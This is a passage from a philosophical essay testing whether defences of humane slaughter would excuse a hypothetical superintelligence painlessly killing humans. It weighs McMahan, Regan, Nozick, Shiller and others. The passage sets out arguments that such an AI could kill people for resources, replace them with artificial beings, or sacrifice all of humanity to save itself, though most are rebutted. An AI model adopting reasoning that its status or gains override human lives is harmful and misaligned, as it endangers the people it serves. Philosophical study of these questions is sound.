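On the time-relative interest account, how much a victim loses by dying depends on facts about the victim, not the killer. In the formula used earlier for the steer, the loss depends only on the well-being the victim would have had in each later year and on the strength of the victim's links with itself in that year. McMahan makes the strength of any interest depend on these two things alone. The account therefore gives no support to the idea that the loss of a human life would be small from a superintelligence's point of view, as the loss of a hen's life seems small to many people.

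Suppose, as before, that an adult's connectedness factor starts at 0.99 and falls by 1 per cent a year. Someone who would have had forty more good years then loses about 33 units, whether the cause of death is a burglar, a falling rock or a superintelligence. On this account, a hen's death counts for less because she is only weakly connected to her own future, and the farmer's greater intelligence makes no difference.

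McMahan's fuller definition includes how rich a mental life is, so to a superintelligence that forgets nothing and pursues a thousand plans at once, a person's links over time could look as thin as a cow's look to us. If it measured richness by its own standard and every human factor shrank to a tenth, a steer's loss would shrink to a tenth too. The human victims would still lose the same years, with the same memories and plans running through them. Only the comparison with the superintelligence's own interests would change, so it would in effect be giving human losses less weight.

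That weight could fall. The next table shows how much the superintelligence would have to gain to outweigh the death of one adult who loses 33 units, where one unit is the value of a good human year.

| Weight given to the human's loss | Gain needed to outweigh one death |
|---|---|
| Full weight | about 33 years |
| One tenth | about 3.3 years |
| 0.5 per cent | about 2 months |
| One millionth | about 17 minutes |

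On the earlier invented figures, four meals outweighed a chicken's life at any weight below 0.5 per cent, which is the weight used in the 0.5 per cent row. A superintelligence that gave people the same weight could kill a person to gain two good months of its own.

McMahan would reject this calculation for adults because he thinks killing a person is seriously wrong however little they lose. The accounts of the loss and the wrong both depend on what the victim is like, so anyone excusing the superintelligence has to argue that its interests or status override what it would otherwise owe to people.

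### Babies

The reasons against killing adults apply much less clearly to babies. A newborn has no plans, no authority over its own life in McMahan's sense, and only weak links to its future. McMahan thinks that killing one painlessly frustrates at most a very weak interest, though one of the same kind as an adult's.

People who hold such views usually add that there is another reason not to kill babies, which is that their parents love them and the killing leaves a bereaved family. In this case the parents die at the same instant. The killing still frustrates the parents' wish for their children to live, and it may wrong the parents for that reason, but that would not be a wrong to the babies.

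What the baby itself loses depends heavily on the account.

- On the undiscounted deprivation account, babies lose more than anyone else, because they have the most years ahead of them.
- On Belshaw's view, death is not bad for them in the way that matters, because they have never wanted a future.
- On the time-relative account, the size of the loss depends on the discount. With Millum's multiplier of a quarter, a newborn who would have lived well to 80 loses 20 units, which is less than the adult's 33 but far more than the steer's one.
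- On Regan's and Cochrane's theories of rights, babies have the same claim not to be killed as adults do.

It is consistent to think that the superintelligence wrongs the adults it kills but not their babies. Most people would find this view monstrous, and probably still would if they learned that the babies felt nothing. If they appealed to the babies' potential to become persons, they would have to explain why unrealised potential creates a claim, and the appeal still wouldn't cover children like the orphan who will never become persons.

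### Replacement by better lives

The superintelligence's project might be to create other conscious beings, happier than humans and better at using energy. On the total view, their lives could make up for the lives it ended. In 1974 Nozick asked utilitarians whether it would be all right to kill someone if you immediately created a full-grown person who would be just as happy. Total happiness would not fall, and its distribution would stay the same.

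He thought maximizing average happiness was no better, since it would allow a person to kill everyone else if that would make the killer ecstatic. Suppose eight billion people each have a well-being of 10, and the superintelligence would have 50 after killing them. The average among those alive would rise from about 10 to 50.

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, an article in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that humans should make way for artificial successors. His argument runs roughly as follows:

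1. When a fairly small sacrifice by people alive now would make later generations much better off, people should make it, even if this changes who is born.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently.
3. Resources are limited, so those that keep humans alive could do more good by supporting such beings.
4. Humanity could die out slowly, as people had fewer children, at a low cost to people alive at the time.
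5. So we should let our species die out and leave its resources to artificial successors.

He supports the first step by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves at a far greater loss to future generations. Most people think it is wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even though different people will be born as a result. He thinks that if we should choose the better future in that case, there is no good reason to stop improving the future once it is as good as it would otherwise have been.

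Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections may make human lives deeper. He answers that it would be very lucky if we had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial beings whatever limitations were good for them. The second is that technology might perfect humans instead. He expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing bodies and minds that evolution shaped for survival, and adds that humans would still need a lot of land and food. The third is that humans may add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a small human population would be enough to preserve the species.

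Shiller admits that readers could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They might doubt that artificial minds can be conscious, or that we could ever know whether they are. The claim that replacement would require little sacrifice is also doubtful, because many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and many care about what happens to humanity after they die. Shiller says that people may have the right to choose natural children, and he leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty or just the decent thing to do.

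None of this defends the killing in this case. Shiller explicitly rules out forcing replacement on people who already exist, and he doesn't propose that anyone kill themselves. But his principle alone doesn't explain why the superintelligence must let people die out naturally instead of killing them. The principle applies only when existing people would lose little, and on an Epicurean view they might lose less from an instant, painless death than from a slow decline with few children. To rule out killing them, Shiller needs to hold that death harms those who die or that they have a right not to be killed.

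McMahan's more limited view of replaceability also needs that right. On the earlier figures, the adult has an interest of about 33 in staying alive, and the impersonal value of their forty years, weighted at a tenth, adds 4. At the same weight, creating an artificial being with a thousand equally good years would add 100, which is enough to outweigh the deaths of two such people. In McMahan's view, only the constraint against killing rules out killing them to create that being, and he doesn't think the constraint is absolute.

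*There are two moral worldviews*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers whether utilitarians should accept being replaced by an AI that successfully maximizes value. One reply is that an aligned AI, meaning one with the right values, would replace people only if that were the right thing to do. This will reassure only readers who think the right values would not recommend replacing people.

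### Rights when nobody ranks higher

Theories of rights provide the most direct case against killing adults, as long as the superintelligence has no higher status than its victims. Regan grants rights to subjects of a life, and Cochrane grants them to sentient beings. Humans are both, so on either theory they have a claim that the superintelligence's project doesn't override. Korsgaard would ask what the victims would plausibly agree to, and it is hard to imagine many people agreeing to be killed this way.

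A defender of the superintelligence could reply that it doesn't use anyone. It wants the land, and people's deaths are only a side effect, whereas a farmer needs the cow's body. An example from Nozick makes this distinction look unimportant. He imagines that you enjoy swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place to do it, and swinging would smash her skull. You don't want her dead, and you could do another exercise that is slightly less fun. Few people would think the extra fun justified killing her.

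Regan's lifeboat principle is more useful to the superintelligence. Suppose the power supply is failing, and either the superintelligence or humanity can survive, but not both. Everyone is in the same danger, so on Regan's principle only the size of each individual's loss matters, not the number of individuals. If the superintelligence would lose a million good years and no human would lose more than a hundred, the principle apparently permits it to sacrifice all eight billion people to save itself. Our equal status would not protect us, just as it did not protect the dog in the lifeboat.

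In the original case, though, people were safe until the superintelligence killed them. Regan's principle doesn't allow the superintelligence to shift its own problems onto them, just as it doesn't allow researchers to infect healthy dogs.

### Nozick's scale

Many people who eat meat hold something like the view Nozick calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice and even kill an animal if others gain more than it loses, but they may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, except perhaps under far more stringent conditions. Nozick thinks this gives animals too little, because people may go on sacrificing them indefinitely if people always gain more than the animals lose.

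Robert Nozick had a similar objection to utilitarianism for people, which is that it seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than others lose. A superintelligence might be such a being. Even if it gave each human's well-being the same weight as its own, its gains could be so large that they always outweighed human losses in a simple sum.

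Nozick also asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals. He describes three levels of moral status:

| Status | For whose sake others may sacrifice the individual |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's |
| 2 | Only individuals higher on the scale |
| 3 | Individuals at the same level or higher |

People generally assume that humans may not be sacrificed for anyone (status 1), while animals may be sacrificed for beings at their own level or higher (status 3). *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* raises the possibility that humans have status 2, which would mean they may be sacrificed for higher beings but not for each other. Both views of humans forbid killing one person for the benefit of another, and we have never met a higher being, so the views agree about every case that people have actually faced. Our confidence that people may not be sacrificed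 is therefore weak evidence against status 2.

Nozick imagines visitors whose children go through all the human stages of moral development and then fourteen more. The adults say they are permitted to sacrifice us for the sake of their higher capacities, but they can't explain why in terms we would understand. Nozick replies that later stages need not be better, since senility also comes last. Farmers have sincerely believed that their own higher capacities permit them to sacrifice pigs. A superintelligence that made the same claim about us might be right, but it would also have a great deal to gain from being believed.

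A better way to decide is to ask what makes it wrong to sacrifice people. Nozick doubts that intelligence or free choice alone explains this, and suggests that the explanation lies in the ability to guide one's life by an overall idea of how it should go. If he is right, sacrificing humans would still be wrong after a more intelligent being appeared, because they would still have this ability.

### A second threshold

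That reply depends on there being only one threshold. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, takes seriously the possibility of another one above us. He imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced individuals whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. They also live longer and can have much more well-being.

Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if nothing else would prevent the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. Supra-persons might be equal to one another but above persons, just as persons are equal to one another but above animals.

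These numbers would do very little to justify the superintelligence's killing. If it must save 900 supra-persons from wrongful killing for each person it kills, it could kill eight billion people only to save about seven trillion supra-persons. Wanting their land would be far from a sufficient reason. A second threshold would excuse the killing only if it lowered human protection much further, towards the level that animals have now.

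By McMahan's description, supra-persons are further above us than we are above chimpanzees. Most people think doctors may kill a chimpanzee to save two children, so it is unclear why a human in a world of supra-persons would lose only about a tenth of their protection. McMahan can answer that humans would still be above the lower threshold, because they would still be persons. But then he has to explain why crossing the lower threshold matters so much more than crossing the upper one.

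The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that there is a moral status above that of people. In his view, people have their status because they can be accountable for reasons, and strengthening this ability produces an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we still treat them as equals. Similarly, anyone who can make and understand a promise has a claim that others keep their promises to them, and understanding promises brilliantly doesn't make that claim stronger.

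Critics find it odd that, on this view, losing enough of the ability to reason lowers someone's moral status, but gaining more never raises it. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that simply adding more of the same ability wouldn't raise it. But McMahan points out that self-consciousness and rationality probably arose from improvements to abilities that animals already had, so further improvements might also produce new abilities. He suggests these could include a kind of free will that many philosophers doubt humans have, or the ability to experience others' mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

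It isn't obvious that such abilities would weaken our claims. A being that could feel everything its victims felt would better understand what it was taking from them. That might make the being more admirable when it acted well, as Buchanan thinks, without entitling it to sacrifice anyone, just as we don't think saints are entitled to kill ordinary people for their organs.

But people who reject any link between mental capacity and status face a different difficulty. McMahan notes that if humans have the same status as supra-persons, and people with the most severe cognitive impairments have the same status as other humans, then people with those impairments also have the same status as supra-persons. The mental gap between these two groups would be more than twice as great as the gap between us and the most advanced animals. Anyone who thinks the larger gap makes no difference to status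 can hardly cite the smaller one to explain why people may kill pigs.

Nicholas Agar thinks that a moral status higher than ours is possible, even if we can't describe what would confer it. Stones matter less than animals and animals less than persons, and he sees no reason to assume that the series ends with us. He concludes that it would be wrong to create "post-persons", beings with this higher status, because they might be justified in sacrificing us. Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion, for the reason given in his title, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. If Agar is right, people killed by a superintelligence of higher status would have a complaint against whoever built it, even if they had none against the superintelligence.

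*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) imagines an AI system capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human, and asks whether rescuers should save it before us, as they would save a baby before a dog. The alternative is that everyone above the highest threshold for moral status has equal status, however superhuman some of them are. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that agents with superhuman status could legitimately claim most scarce resources, even at humanity's expense.

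*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes two ways moral status could affect protections, which helps to show what people would lose. If status affects only their weight, everyone has the same kinds of protection, but they count for more in some individuals than in others. If it affects their content, individuals at different levels of status have different kinds of protection. The paper also notes that Wendler (2023) denies that any properties enhance moral status.

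If humans' moral claims differed from the superintelligence's only in weight, humans would keep a right not to be killed, though the superintelligence's interests might override it more easily. If the claims differed in content, humans could still be protected against cruelty but not against painless killing. Bentham and most people since have treated animals this way. The superintelligence in this case applies the same rule to humans, and follows it more closely than most farmers do.

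### Which defences of slaughter would excuse the killing

Bentham's two reasons for allowing people to kill animals also apply to these humans. They didn't spend long anticipating their deaths, which were quicker and less painful than most natural deaths, including many in hospitals. If his claim that animals are "never the worse for being dead" is true because the dead don't exist, it is also true of humans.

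The claim that animals owe their lives to the farm also applies to the humans in this case. Suppose the superintelligence reared these generations only because it planned to kill them. On Logan's principle, a good enough life offsets the killing. Logan could reply that anyone who rears people has a duty to go on caring for them, but farmers may have a similar duty to animals. Nozick objected to the human version of the argument long before, using the case of a couple who have an extra child only in order to kill it at twenty-three.

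The table shows how far the main defences reach, assuming that each is sound when applied to animals.

| Defence of humane slaughter | Excuses killing adults? | Excuses killing babies? |
|---|---|---|
| Death takes nothing from the one who dies | Yes | Yes |
| They would not have lived without the plan to kill them | Yes | Only if they have lived long enough |
| Equally happy individuals will replace them | Yes | Yes |
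| They have no desires about the future | No | Yes |
| They have only weak links with their future | No | Perhaps, if the discount is steep |
| They are not persons | No | Yes, for a good enough reason |
| The killer gains more than they lose | If the gain is large enough | If the gain is large enough |
| The killer has a higher moral status | If status keeps rising above persons | If status keeps rising above persons |

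A meat-eater can avoid excusing the superintelligence by relying only on defences that don't apply to adult humans. These defences depend the most on what animals' minds are like, so someone who uses them to justify eating pork needs to know a good deal about pigs' minds. None of them gives human babies the protection that most people think babies have.

A meat-eater could also say that humans matter more simply because they are human. If this means that everyone should be loyal to their own species, it gives a superintelligence no reason to spare us, since it doesn't belong to ours. To condemn the killing, the meat-eater has to claim that being human gives someone a high status that every moral agent, human or not, must respect. This would protect babies as well as adults. But the superintelligence could fairly ask why being human should matter to it, if the reason can't be mental capacities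 that some humans lack and some animals share.
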